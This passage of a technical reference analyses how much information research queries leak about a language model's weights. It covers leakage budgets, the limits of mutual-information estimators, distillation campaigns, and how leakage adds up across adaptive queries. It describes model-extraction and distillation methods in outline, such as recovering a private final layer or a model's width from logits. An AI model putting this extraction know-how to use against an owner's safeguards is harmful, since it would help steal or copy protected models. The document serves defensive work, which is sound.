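N ≥ ((1 − ε)B − 1) / I.

This assumes that the total leakage from N queries is at most N × I. Whether that holds is a separate question. For the coin flip, B is 1 and the right-hand side is negative, so the formula correctly rules nothing out.

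For a model, B should be the size of the smallest copy that would satisfy a thief. At 4 bits per weight, the example model is 282 billion bits. A response containing one residual stream after one layer is 131,072 bits. If all of them were leakage, a thief who wanted a 99% chance of success would need at least 2.1 million such responses. If a statistical estimate showed that no response leaked more than a tenth of its size, the minimum would rise to 21 million (both calculated for this reference). The owner could then allow ten times as much research with the same protection.

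However, the protection is weaker than it looks. Rearranging the formula gives

P(thief recovers the secret) ≤ (total leakage + 1) / B.

A leakage budget of 1% of B therefore guarantees only that the chance of a complete loss is at most about 1%. Capping response size at 1% of B would make a correct guess practically impossible, because the cap also stops Smith's program, which occasionally prints the whole secret.

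To guarantee a chance of at most one in a million, the owner would have to limit total leakage to about 282,000 bits, roughly two residual-stream vectors. An honest transformer is very unlikely to behave like that program, but an estimate of average leakage alone can't rule it out.

### What earlier measurements counted

Several groups have tried to measure how far an extraction attack has progressed. None of their figures measures bits about the weights, though some look as if they could go straight into a leakage budget.

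*AIRAVATA* (Duddu and Rao, 2019) gives figures in bits for six attributes of a model, such as its number of layers. The figures range from 0.227 bits, for the values of the weights, to 0.556 bits. Duddu and Rao listed five types of attack and the attributes that each can reveal. They then rated each of the 32 combinations of attacks as high if it revealed all six attributes, medium if it revealed three to five, and low otherwise. The bits measure how strongly each attribute is associated with that rating. A calculation for this reference reproduces all six figures from the list of combinations alone, without any model or query.

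Other measures concern the training data. In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) score each query by how closely the query and its answer correlate with the training data. They subtract the overlap with earlier queries so that only new information counts, as it should in a leakage estimate. They say their monitor aims for the theoretical maximum leakage. But on a simple spam filter, it estimated extraction at only 61% when the copy already agreed with the original on 70% of test emails, and at 82% when they agreed on 90%. These percentages are also hard to interpret, since a copy that guessed at random would agree about half the time.

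A query's resemblance to the training data is a poor measure of how much its answer reveals about the weights. The few queries that reveal a linear model's weights need not resemble its training data, so a monitor that scores queries by that resemblance could give them low scores.

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) require more computing time from users whose queries leak more. The owner trains several models on the training data and has them vote on each query. Close votes suggest that the answer depends on particular training examples, so they raise the query's privacy cost. As a user's total privacy cost grows, the user's computer must solve harder puzzles before the server releases an answer. Attackers' privacy costs rose up to seven times as fast as those of ordinary users. The puzzles multiplied attackers'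 computing time by up to 100, and that of ordinary users by less than two.

This is an appealing way to enforce a budget because it slows people down instead of cutting them off. But the ordinary users in these tests sent typical inputs in random order. Interpretability researchers often choose strange prompts, so the system would probably slow them down as it does attackers.

Two further projects measure information about a model's predictions. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) chooses queries to maximise the mutual information between the target's predictions and those of a copy. With about 1,000 to 8,500 queries, the copies reached roughly 60–95% of the target's accuracy. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a defence, alters a classifier's probabilities to reveal as little as possible about the original ones, within a limit on how much the answers may change.

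The strongest version of the defence lowered the accuracy of the best copy from 83.0% to 75.2% on one set of photographs and from 71.3% to 55.6% on another. The copies still learned a good deal from the altered answers, even though the defence limited what those answers revealed about the originals. Both projects study functional copies, and their measures would not change if a quite different set of weights produced the same predictions.

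### Estimators that err on the wrong side

An owner could try to apply MINE, NWJ or InfoNCE directly to responses and weights. However, all three produce lower bounds on the mutual information, and a limit on access needs an upper bound. If an estimator returns 7 bits, the leakage is probably at least 7 bits, but it could be 7 million.

Kaneko and Baldwin call it conservative to take the highest of three lower bounds. That is reasonable for showing that a model leaks, but not for showing that a limit is safe, because the actual leakage may be higher than the bound.

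The gap can be very large. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) tested the estimators on artificial data for which they could calculate the right answer, and even used that answer to tune each estimator. The table converts some of their results to bits.

| True mutual information | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
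| 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 49.9 | 72.8 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

InfoNCE can't estimate more than 7 bits when the network has to pick the true partner from a batch of 128, because log₂ 128 is 7. Kaneko and Baldwin used batches of 32, which limits the estimate to 5 bits. That was enough for a one-bit label but would be far too low for weights.

Better engineering cannot remove the problem. McAllester and Stratos proved a limit on any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound that holds 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. With at least 96% probability, the bound it returns is no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

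The reason resembles the birthday problem. If a variable has many more than N² equally likely values, N samples will probably contain no repeats. The samples then look the same whether the variable has a thousand times N² values or infinitely many, so nobody can use them to certify more entropy than a variable with a thousand times N² values would have.

With a million samples, an owner can certify at most about 47 bits of leakage. Certifying that a response leaks 131,072 bits, the response size of one residual stream, would take a number of samples nearly 20,000 digits long (both figures calculated for this reference). An owner therefore cannot prove a large leak from samples alone, and a small certified figure is not evidence that the leak is small.

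The method in the last column of the table does much better. It fits one statistical model to estimate the variable's entropy and another to estimate its entropy given its partner, then subtracts the second estimate from the first. Each estimate tends to be too high, so their difference can be wrong in either direction. When McAllester and Stratos applied the method to randomly paired news articles, they got −2.4 bits, although true mutual information is never negative.

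### A Gaussian approximation

The theorem applies to methods that use no information about the distribution beyond the samples. An owner knows much more, including the exact computation that turns weights into answers. With some simplifying assumptions, the owner can use this knowledge to derive a formula for the leakage.

Suppose the recipient's beliefs about the weights θ follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties go together. Suppose also that the weights are close enough to μ for the response to change in proportion to them. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each number in the response changes with each weight. If the server adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number, the response is

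Z ≈ f(μ) + J(θ − μ) + noise.

From the recipient's point of view, Z then has covariance JΣJᵀ + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. Someone who knew the weights would be uncertain only about the noise, whose covariance is σ²I. The entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance, plus a constant that depends only on the number of entries. Subtracting one entropy from the other cancels the constants and leaves

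leakage ≈ ½ log₂ det(I + JΣJᵀ/σ²).

For example, a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the recipient's uncertainty about each has a standard deviation of 1. The server returns w₁ + w₂ with noise of standard deviation 0.1. J is the row (1, 1), so JΣJᵀ is 2 and the leakage is ½ log₂(1 + 2/0.01), or 3.83 bits. If the recipient then asks for w₁ − w₂, the answer leaks another 3.83 bits. Asking for w₁ + w₂ again leaks only about 0.5 bits, because the fresh noise lets the recipient average the two answers. The repeated query would leak nothing if the server reused the noise.

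The result depends heavily on two numbers that the owner must choose. The table gives the leakage, in bits, from the first answer, calculated for this report.

| Recipient's uncertainty about each weight | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 3.83 | 7.14 |
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 0.79 | 3.83 |

When the noise is small, reducing it tenfold adds about 3.3 bits per independent number in the response, and with no noise the formula gives infinity. A server that returns exact values rounded to 16 bits adds no random noise, so an owner who uses the size of the rounding error as σ gets a rough approximation without any guarantee.

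A recipient who already knows the weights to within 0.1, perhaps from a related open model, receives fewer bits from each answer than one who knows them only to within 1, but also has less left to learn. If the owner calculates the leakage for the well-informed recipient but uses the full weight file as the size of the secret, the budget will be much too generous. The owner has to calculate both figures using the same assumptions about what the recipient already knows.

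For the example model, J would have 8,192 rows for a single residual stream and a column for each of the 70.55 billion weights. Each row is a gradient with respect to all the weights. The full Σ would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, so the owner would also have to simplify it drastically, for example by treating the weights as independent. If the recipient knows little about the weights, the assumption that responses change linearly with them fails.

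A theorem from data privacy research avoids that last assumption. *PAC Privacy* (2022) proves that, for any deterministic program that processes secret data and adds Gaussian noise to the output, the covariance of the output alone gives an upper bound on the mutual information. When the secret is a model's weights, the actual covariance of the responses replaces JΣJᵀ. The function no longer has to be linear, and the recipient's beliefs no longer have to be Gaussian, because a Gaussian variable has the highest entropy of any variable with the same covariance. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses this bound to choose enough noise to stay within a set budget at a chosen confidence level.

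This is an upper bound, which is what a limit on access requires. But the owner has to estimate the covariance from samples, and each sample is a complete set of weights that the recipient considers plausible. The margin for sampling error in *PAC Privacy* becomes small only when there are far more samples than entries in the output. One residual stream has 8,192 entries, so the owner would have to create and run well over 8,192 alternative versions of a 70-billion-weight model. The bound would be only as reliable as the owner's judgment of which weights are plausible.

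### Charging for unpredictable bits

If the server adds no noise, the owner can use a different upper bound. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) sets out one upper bound alongside several lower bounds, and gives special treatment to cases in which the distribution of the response given the secret is known. An owner who runs a deterministic server is in that position, since the weights and the query fix the response. The upper bound then reduces to the average of

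log₂(1/q(Z)),

where q(Z) is the probability that some predictor gave to the response before the server sent it. McAllester and Stratos show that a modest number of samples can estimate this kind of average accurately even when it is large, so their limit on lower bounds does not apply. However, the average is again over all the weights the recipient considers possible, and the owner has only one real model to sample from.

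The owner can avoid this by counting the bits in each response individually. A response to which the predictor gave probability q takes about log₂(1/q) bits to encode, so predictable responses take fewer bits. If the server adds up these lengths and stops before the total exceeds L bits, the recipient can end up with at most about 2ᴸ different sets of answers. This gives the owner essentially the same guarantee as a cap on response size, including the protection against rare total losses, without assuming anything about the recipient's beliefs. With a bad predictor, the server counts too many bits, but the limit is still safe.

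The predictor must not use the secret weights, except through answers the researcher already has. Otherwise, it could predict every answer perfectly, and the estimated leakage would be zero. But it can learn from those earlier answers to recognise repeated queries and the subspace that contains the logits.

How much this would help with activations depends on the predictor. If an activation follows a bell curve, its 16-bit value has an entropy of about 10.5 bits. A predictor that explained 99% of the variance would lower this by only 3.3 bits, to 7.1, because most of the digits would remain unpredictable. Researchers could then receive slightly more than twice as many activations as under a cap on response size. Noise would help much more. If the server added noise with a standard deviation 7% of the activation's, the Gaussian bound with the same predictor would fall to 0.79 bits per number,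 about a twentieth of the response size. These figures were calculated for this reference, and the last one relies on the assumed prior in a way that the encoded lengths do not.

A predictor that accurate may be realistic for a model that a company has adapted from a public one. It is much less likely for a model trained from scratch, because separately trained networks generally arrange their activations differently. An owner could measure how well prediction works across models today by building a predictor from one open model and using it to encode the activations of another.

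## The case against measuring bits about weights

Even an exact count of leaked bits could be a poor guide to what an owner stands to lose. Companies protect weights because of what the model can do, and a functional copy can do much of the same without having the same weights. A bit count also doesn't reflect what the bits describe, and some short facts are worth more to a competitor than billions of digits from the weights.

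### Copies made from text

Distillation is the usual way to make a functional copy of a language model. A developer sends prompts to a strong model (the teacher), collects its answers, and trains another model (the student) to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government published counts of what they describe as unauthorised distillation by Chinese companies.

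In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three companies. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributed about 190 million more to five. The table combines both reports. Some account counts cover only part of the period.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
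|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before February 23, 2026 | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot | before February 23, 2026 | over 3.4 million | see above |
| MiniMax | before February 23, 2026 | over 13 million | see above |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
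| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million | not stated |

These counts cover what Anthropic detected and can change a lot. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026) describes a letter to US senators that listed Alibaba's total for April to June as 28.8 million exchanges, through about 25,000 accounts. The later figure for May to July is five times as high. Activity may have surged in the summer, or Anthropic may have later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

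In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. They gave only rough totals of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since late 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

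OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, reports that the operators of a similar campaign also got what they wanted from the model's answers, without breaking the company's encryption or compromising a database.

It is less clear how much distillation improved the copies. The US agencies call it the core of these companies' development strategy. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article responding to the February counts, doubts that it was crucial. It describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible and notes that training on a teacher's answers sometimes makes a student model worse. Exchange counts also include work other than copying. For example, most of Zhipu's traffic in one ten-day period was for cleaning up text it had already collected.

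*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes a more direct test by Anthropic. A student trained on the full written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while a student trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%. The article gives no score for the student before this training, so we can't tell how much of the 80.4% came from Claude. But the student clearly learned something valuable from the longer text without access to Claude's weights.

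### One campaign in bits

We need three assumptions to compare such a campaign with a weight file. The first is Interconnects' guess that each answer contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The second is that a token takes 17 bits, as in the example model. The third is that Claude, whose size is not public, has 1.8 trillion weights, the number Brown and colleagues assumed for a frontier model. At 16 bits each, those weights make a file of 28.8 trillion bits.

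On these assumptions, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contain 130–325 billion tokens, or 2.2–5.5 trillion bits, which is 8–19% of the file. If the text compressed to 0.18 of its size, as Rinberg and colleagues found for chatbot conversations, the share would be 1.4–3.5%. All these figures are this reference's own calculations. The least certain input is the length of the answers. The agencies' "billions of tokens" across "millions of exchanges" would fit an average nearer to 1,000 tokens, which would cut MiniMax's total to about 0.8% of the file before compression.

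A leakage budget of a tenth of the file would have allowed the whole MiniMax campaign at the lower of Interconnects' two estimates, or at either estimate if the owner counted compressed text, even though such a budget sounds strict to somebody worried about stolen weights. Useful training sets can be smaller still. Interconnects mentions one of 20 billion tokens, used for the open model Olmo 3, that somebody could build from a teacher model's answers. By the same calculation, it would be about 1.2% of the file's size.

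The number of tokens is also only a crude measure of a copy's quality. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the student's abilities depend partly on how many answers its developer can collect and how much computing power is available for training. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that a developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. A billion tokens of difficult programming could therefore help a competitor far more than a billion tokens of small talk, although both use the same amount of the budget.

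### Secrets of a few bits

Some of what owners want to hide takes very few bits. A model width of up to 8,192 fits into 13 bits, which is less space than one token of text takes. When Carlini and colleagues recovered the widths of OpenAI's models from their logits, OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. They published the widths of three older models, reasoning that disclosure could no longer do harm because OpenAI had retired them.

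Width tends to increase with model size, so a competitor can use it to guess how large a model is, which might help it estimate what the model cost to train and run. OpenAI's request shows that the company cared about those 13 bits, though it doesn't prove that disclosing them would have harmed the company. A budget measured in billions of bits could not have protected them. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues make the same point about intruders, who may still be able to send out small secrets at rates far too slow to steal a weight file.

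A leakage estimate might not count the model's width, because most calculations assume the recipient already knows the architecture and is uncertain only about the values of the weights. For that recipient, the width has no entropy, so revealing it leaks zero bits.

### Equal bits, unequal worth

The example model's main dimensions are its number of layers, its width, its feed-forward width, its two counts of attention heads and its vocabulary size. Written as binary numbers, these six take 64 bits in total. The last binary digits of all the weights take 70.55 billion bits, and rounding the weights to 8 bits would discard them with little effect on the model. In a measure that adds up bits, those digits count about a billion times as much as the dimensions.

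The mismatch is greatest when a company has privately adapted a public model, so that only the adaptation is secret. An adapter often represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. If an adapter for the example model covers every attention and feed-forward matrix, and its thin matrices are 8 numbers across, it contains about 104 million weights, or 1.7 billion bits, by a calculation made for this reference. That is 0.15% of the full file, so a leakage budget of 1% of the file would be more than six times the size of the entire secret.

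An even smaller secret would be a private final layer on top of a public model. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2021 that extracted such layers. If the public part has a width of 8,192 and the private layer sorts texts into ten categories, the secret is 81,920 weights. At 16 bits each, that is 1.3 million bits, fewer than in one full logit vector from the example model. The attack is also more complete than the one on OpenAI's models, because anyone can run the public part to compute the final layer's inputs. Given those inputs, 8,192 varied answers determine the layer exactly, apart from rounding.

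Defenders of weight budgets can reply that a recipient who has the base model is uncertain only about the private part, so in these two cases the company should set its budget as a share of the adapter or the final layer, not of the full file. This works, but it doesn't help with the 64 bits of architecture or the 70.55 billion nearly worthless digits, which require a measure that distinguishes valuable bits from worthless ones.

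### Weighting leakage by gain

Quantitative information flow, the field that measures what programs reveal about their secrets, has a measure called g-leakage that can do this. Geoffrey Smith, who devised the program that occasionally prints its whole secret, introduced it in 2012 with Mário Alvim, Kostas Chatzikokolakis and Catuscia Palamidessi.

The g stands for a gain function. For every action a that an adversary might take and every value s that the secret might have, g(a, s) states how much the adversary would gain. The action could be a guess at the whole secret, a guess at part of it, or a decision such as which model to build. Before seeing any response, an adversary who thinks the secret is s with probability p(s) picks the action with the highest expected gain:

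V(before) = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) g(a, s).

After seeing a response z, the adversary can pick a different action. If the server returns z with probability P(z|s) when the secret is s, the expected gain becomes

V(after) = Σ_z maxₐ Σₛ p(s) P(z|s) g(a, s).

The multiplicative g-leakage is V(after) divided by V(before). A value of 1 means the response was useless to this adversary, and a value of 2 means the response doubled the adversary's expected gain.

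For example, suppose a secret consists of whether the model uses a certain new design and the last eight binary digits of a single weight, with all combinations equally likely. A competitor would gain 100 from guessing the design correctly and 1 from guessing all eight digits. With no information, the competitor expects 50 from the first guess and 1/256 from the second. The table compares a response that reveals the design with one that reveals the digits.

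| Response reveals | Leakage in bits | Expected gain before | Expected gain after | g-leakage | Highest possible g-leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The design | 1 | 50.004 | 100.004 | 2.00 | 2 |
| The eight digits | 8 | 50.004 | 51 | 1.02 | 256 |

By Shannon's measure, the second response leaks eight times as much as the first. By the competitor's gain, the first is far more damaging.

The last column comes from a theorem. For any gain function without negative values, and whatever the adversary believes beforehand,

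V(after) / V(before) ≤ Σ_z maxₛ P(z|s).

The proof replaces each P(z|s) in the formula for V(after) with the largest value it takes for any secret. Because no gain is negative, this cannot lower the total, which becomes V(before) multiplied by the sum on the right. The logarithm of that sum is a form of channel capacity called min-capacity. For a deterministic server, each P(z|s) is 0 or 1, and the sum is the number of different responses the server could give. A response of n bits therefore multiplies the adversary's expected gain by at most 2ⁿ.

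This generalises the guessing bound behind the cap on response size. That bound covers only the case where the adversary gains 1 for guessing the whole secret and 0 otherwise. Capping response size gives the owner a guarantee that holds for every gain function, even unforeseen ones. Smith's program shows that mutual information gives no such guarantee.

The guarantee is weakest for functional copies. Someone trying to guess the example model's 4-bit version exactly starts with a tiny chance of success, about 1 in 2 to the power of 282 billion if all versions are equally likely, and doubling that chance a few million times still leaves it tiny. A competitor who wants a similar model starts with the best open one. If that model already provides half the value of the secret model, no response can more than double the competitor's gain. The theorem allows even a one-bit response to double it,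 so it rules nothing out in this case.

An owner could instead choose a gain function that rewards similar behaviour and calculate the g-leakage directly. This would in principle measure the right loss, but someone would have to put a value on every possible imitation of the model and work out the best one a competitor could build after each response, which is much harder than estimating mutual information. The formula also assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, because the student's developer gets text that would otherwise take a lot of hardware to produce. Neither g-leakage nor mutual information counts the computing time a competitor saves.

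### Theft and copying as separate risks

The other reply is that a weight budget only has to prevent the theft of weights. A thief with the weights can immediately run the original model at full strength, without the server's safeguards. A distiller gets only an approximation, and even that takes a good base model and a lot of hardware. Interconnects adds that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising on its own attempts, and that a teacher's answers cannot replace that practice.

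Anyone who can buy ordinary text access can already try distillation, so it seems unfair to blame researchers' queries for it. Companies also have defences against distillation that don't require an estimate of bits about weights. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collected by 90–99%. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These defences work by spotting suspicious accounts and prompts and by hiding the model's written reasoning.

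This division of labour seems right. A company can have one limit for weight theft and other rules for copying. But it then can't present the limit on weight theft as evidence that research access is safe in general. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether partial weight theft is a greater threat than the distillation that text access already allows.

The defences against copying may also fail on a research server. If a company hides its model's reasoning from customers, giving a researcher the logits at each step would expose that reasoning, since the word with the highest logit is usually a good guess at the next word. This could happen with much of the budget unused.

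### What logits and activations add

Researchers' internal-access queries might make a model easier to copy than text access does. Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the teacher's whole probability distribution, and Interconnects notes that ordinary APIs return too little information to do this. A server that returns full logits would make it possible.

For example, suppose the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 60%. Each sampled answer shows only one word, so a distiller would need about 96 samples from the same prompt to estimate that probability with a standard error of five percentage points (calculated for this report). One logit vector gives the exact probability, along with that of every other token.

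Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a student model with 8 billion weights that scored 55.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems after training on text from its teachers, which were also Alibaba models. Alibaba then had the student write its own answers and trained it to match a teacher's logits on them, which raised the score to 74.4%. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6% and took about ten times as much computing time. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of logits, because Alibaba did not compare them with an equal amount of extra training on text. Still, it suggests that logits can be very useful to a distiller, at least one whose student shares the teacher's vocabulary.

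The 2026 experiments on frontier models compare different kinds of text and don't test logits or activations. In O'Shei's account of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, as in Anthropic's result, students trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that with further training, students taught from easily available data improved as much as students taught from full hidden reasoning. The results may differ because of the amount of further training or the kind of data. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, richer access mainly reduces the training a distiller needs, and withholding it gives less protection than the OpenAI and Anthropic results suggest.

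There is even less evidence about activations. Milli and colleagues found that matching gradients cut the number of queries about tenfold for their larger image classifiers, though it increased the number of values the attacker received. Activations might help a student model in a similar way, but a student with a different width or number of layers cannot copy them directly. Nobody appears to have measured the benefit for a frontier language model.

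Logits probably help with copying a model more than text does per query, but probably not per bit. A full logit vector from the example model is as large as about 120,000 tokens of text, so it would be the better use of a cap only if a student model learned as much from it as from a short book. A cap of 1% of the example model's file size runs out after 5,500 tokens of full logits but would allow 664 million tokens of text, by a calculation made for this reference. A distiller under such a cap would do best to ask for text. An owner who wants to prevent copying therefore needs a separate limit on text, and needs to consider who is asking and what the prompts are for.

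## First dispute: do per-query figures add up and stay valid?

A leakage budget covers thousands of queries, but an owner usually assesses one query at a time. If one response leaks 1 million bits, simple addition gives 1 billion bits for a thousand responses, but the true total could be higher or lower because researchers choose queries after seeing earlier answers, have information from other sources and can share what they receive. Even a budget based on a correct total may protect the weights less than it first seemed to if somebody later finds a better way to use the responses.

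### Adding up adaptive answers

Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two responses. Together they leak H(θ) − H(θ|Z₁,Z₂) bits about the weights θ. Subtracting and adding H(θ|Z₁) splits this into two parts:

I(Z₁,Z₂;θ) = [H(θ) − H(θ|Z₁)] + [H(θ|Z₁) − H(θ|Z₁,Z₂)].

The first bracket is the leakage from the first response. The second bracket is what the second response adds for somebody who already has the first, written I(Z₂;θ|Z₁). Repeating the step for N responses gives the chain rule:

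I(Z₁,…,Z_N;θ) = Σₙ I(Zₙ;θ|Z₁,…,Zₙ₋₁).

Suppose response n leaks at most cₙ bits whatever the earlier answers were. Its term in the sum is an average over the possible earlier answers, so it is at most cₙ, and the total is at most c₁ + … + c_N. This holds even if the researcher uses every answer to choose the next query.

However, the worst case has to cover every possible set of earlier answers. Suppose the secret is a 12-bit number. One query returns its first four bits. Each of sixteen follow-up queries corresponds to one possible value of those four bits, and returns the last eight bits if that value is correct and "no" otherwise. At the start, the first query leaks 4 bits and each follow-up leaks only 0.84 bits, because it returns "no" fifteen times out of sixteen. But a researcher who has asked the first query knows which follow-up will return the other 8 bits, so two queries can leak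 all 12 bits even though their initial figures add up to 4.84.

Kaneko and Baldwin overlook this when they multiply the largest leakage from any one query by the number of queries. They measure that leakage against what the attacker knows at the start, which in this example gives a maximum of 8 bits for two queries.

Counting possible responses avoids the problem. The first query has 16 possible responses and each follow-up has 257, so the owner would record 4 bits for the first query and 8.01 for the follow-up, slightly more than the true total. This figure is the server's min-capacity, which Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, call maximal leakage. They show that the recipient's beliefs affect it only by determining which secrets have nonzero probability. An earlier answer can rule secrets out but cannot add any, so it cannot raise the figure.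 *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) uses this property to prove that the figures add up when later queries depend on earlier answers.

An estimate of mutual information for one assumed set of beliefs has no such protection. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) similarly notes that, for its own measure, which also adds up, a proof for the worst-case beliefs does not imply one for any particular beliefs.

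Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, prove that adaptive querying and fixed lists of queries can eventually extract the same maximum, and that adapting shortens the process by at most a factor equal to the number of distinct queries. That factor is modest for a small database, but the example model accepts more than 16 billion different two-token prompts, so the theorem allows a very large advantage. An owner who tests a budget only with fixed lists of prompts could badly underestimate how fast a skilled researcher learns.

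### Sums that are too high

Adding the per-query figures often overstates the total, especially when answers overlap. For example, the server that reports the sign of a weight gives the wrong sign one time in ten. If the errors are independent, each repeat of the query reveals less than the one before.

| Answers | Sum of the separate figures (bits) | Actual total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
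| 2 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 5.31 | 0.997 |

The figures in the table are this reference's own calculations. The sum of the per-query figures grows without limit, although a sign holds only 1 bit. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (2020) proves in general that the leakage from repeated independent observations approaches its limit exponentially fast.

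Logit vectors from different queries contain overlapping information because they lie in the same subspace. Once a recipient has 8,192 varied logit vectors from the example model, each further one adds only 8,192 new numbers instead of 128,256. At 16 bits per number and ignoring rounding, the per-query figure should then fall from 2.05 million bits to 131,072.

An owner who keeps applying the higher per-query figure to later queries will overcount the leakage. But if the owner measures leakage to a recipient who already has many vectors and applies that lower figure to everyone, the total will miss 15.7 billion bits from the first 8,192 vectors, according to a calculation made for this reference. That is nearly the size of the final matrix. No single per-query figure is right for both stages, so the owner needs a record of what recipients already have.

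### Sums that are too low

Adding per-query figures can also miss a leak completely. Suppose a 4-bit weight is 1011 and the server masks it with a pad of four random bits, 0110. The server returns 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. A recipient who knows nothing about the pad still considers all sixteen weights equally likely, so the response leaks 0 bits. The pad alone also leaks 0 bits about the weight. Anyone who later obtains both can undo the masking and learn all 4 bits.

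The chain rule still holds, because the pad reveals 4 bits about the weight to someone who already has the masked weight. Assessing each piece separately misses those bits.

This could happen on a server that adds noise to its answers. Software usually generates noise from a short starting number called a seed, and anyone who learns the seed can recreate the noise and subtract it. In the earlier example with an accurate predictor, noise reduced the bound on leakage from about 7.1 bits per activation to 0.79. If the seed became known a year later, the bound for every stored response would rise about ninefold, and the owner could not take the responses back.

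A cap on response size survives such surprises. Let S be everything the recipient learns from other sources, before or after the queries. Then

I(Z;θ|S) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ response size.

The cap would have counted the full 4 bits for the masked weight. The bound on guessing the whole secret also still holds. It follows from a lemma by Alwen, Dodis and Wichs, in *Survey*, which states that a response of ℓ bits multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most 2 to the power of ℓ, whatever else the attacker has observed. It is also still safe to count each response at its encoded length.

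An estimate based on assumed beliefs fails when the recipient's knowledge doesn't match the assumption. Issa and colleagues define a version of maximal leakage that accounts for side knowledge, but the owner has to know what that knowledge is to use it. None of these methods counts what the side knowledge itself reveals. If a former employee publishes half of the weights, the owner has to compare the remaining budget with the half still secret.

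### Which weights and which people share a budget

Companies often release updated versions of a model. If a company allowed responses amounting to 5% of the file for each of ten versions, a researcher could collect 50% in total. That would be reasonable for ten unrelated models, but responses from ten similar versions describe largely the same weights.

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* shows how small the difference between versions can be. One more training step on a late checkpoint (a saved version) of Pythia 70M, a small open model, changed no weight in the final matrix by more than 0.000122. That is also the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values around 0.02, so someone who knew a weight of that size before the step could narrow it down to three values afterwards. This leaves at most 1.6 bits of uncertainty instead of about 11 (calculated for this reference).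 Smaller weights have finer spacing, so more values would remain possible for them.

Even so, the step changed the model's outputs detectably. The new final matrix could no longer produce any of the 100 token rankings tested, each of which lists the whole vocabulary in order of probability. The same kind of test could help a recipient find the open model most closely related to a secret one, because a more similar model tends to be able to match more of a ranking's leading tokens. An owner should therefore assume that recipients will find and use any closely related open model.

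Separate budgets per person fail in a similar way. In the example model, a limit of 82 logit vectors per researcher is 1% of what the known attack on the final matrix needs. A hundred researchers with different prompts would have 8,200 vectors between them, which is enough for the whole attack. One of them could collect data that the others had published with their papers, without any conspiracy, or a thief could break into several of their computers.

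Pooling can also save budget, because if all recipients share one account, the owner has to count an identical answer only once, no matter how many people request it. The owner can't apply this rule to separate personal limits, since an answer the group has already received may be new to the person requesting it.

A budget therefore has to cover a set of weights and all versions derived from it, and count the responses given to every recipient. It has to run from the first response until the weights are no longer worth protecting. A monthly allowance can slow the leakage, but the total can't reset each month, because recipients keep what they have already received. Only a model trained independently from a new random starting point can reasonably be given a fresh budget.

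### Enough information but too little computing power

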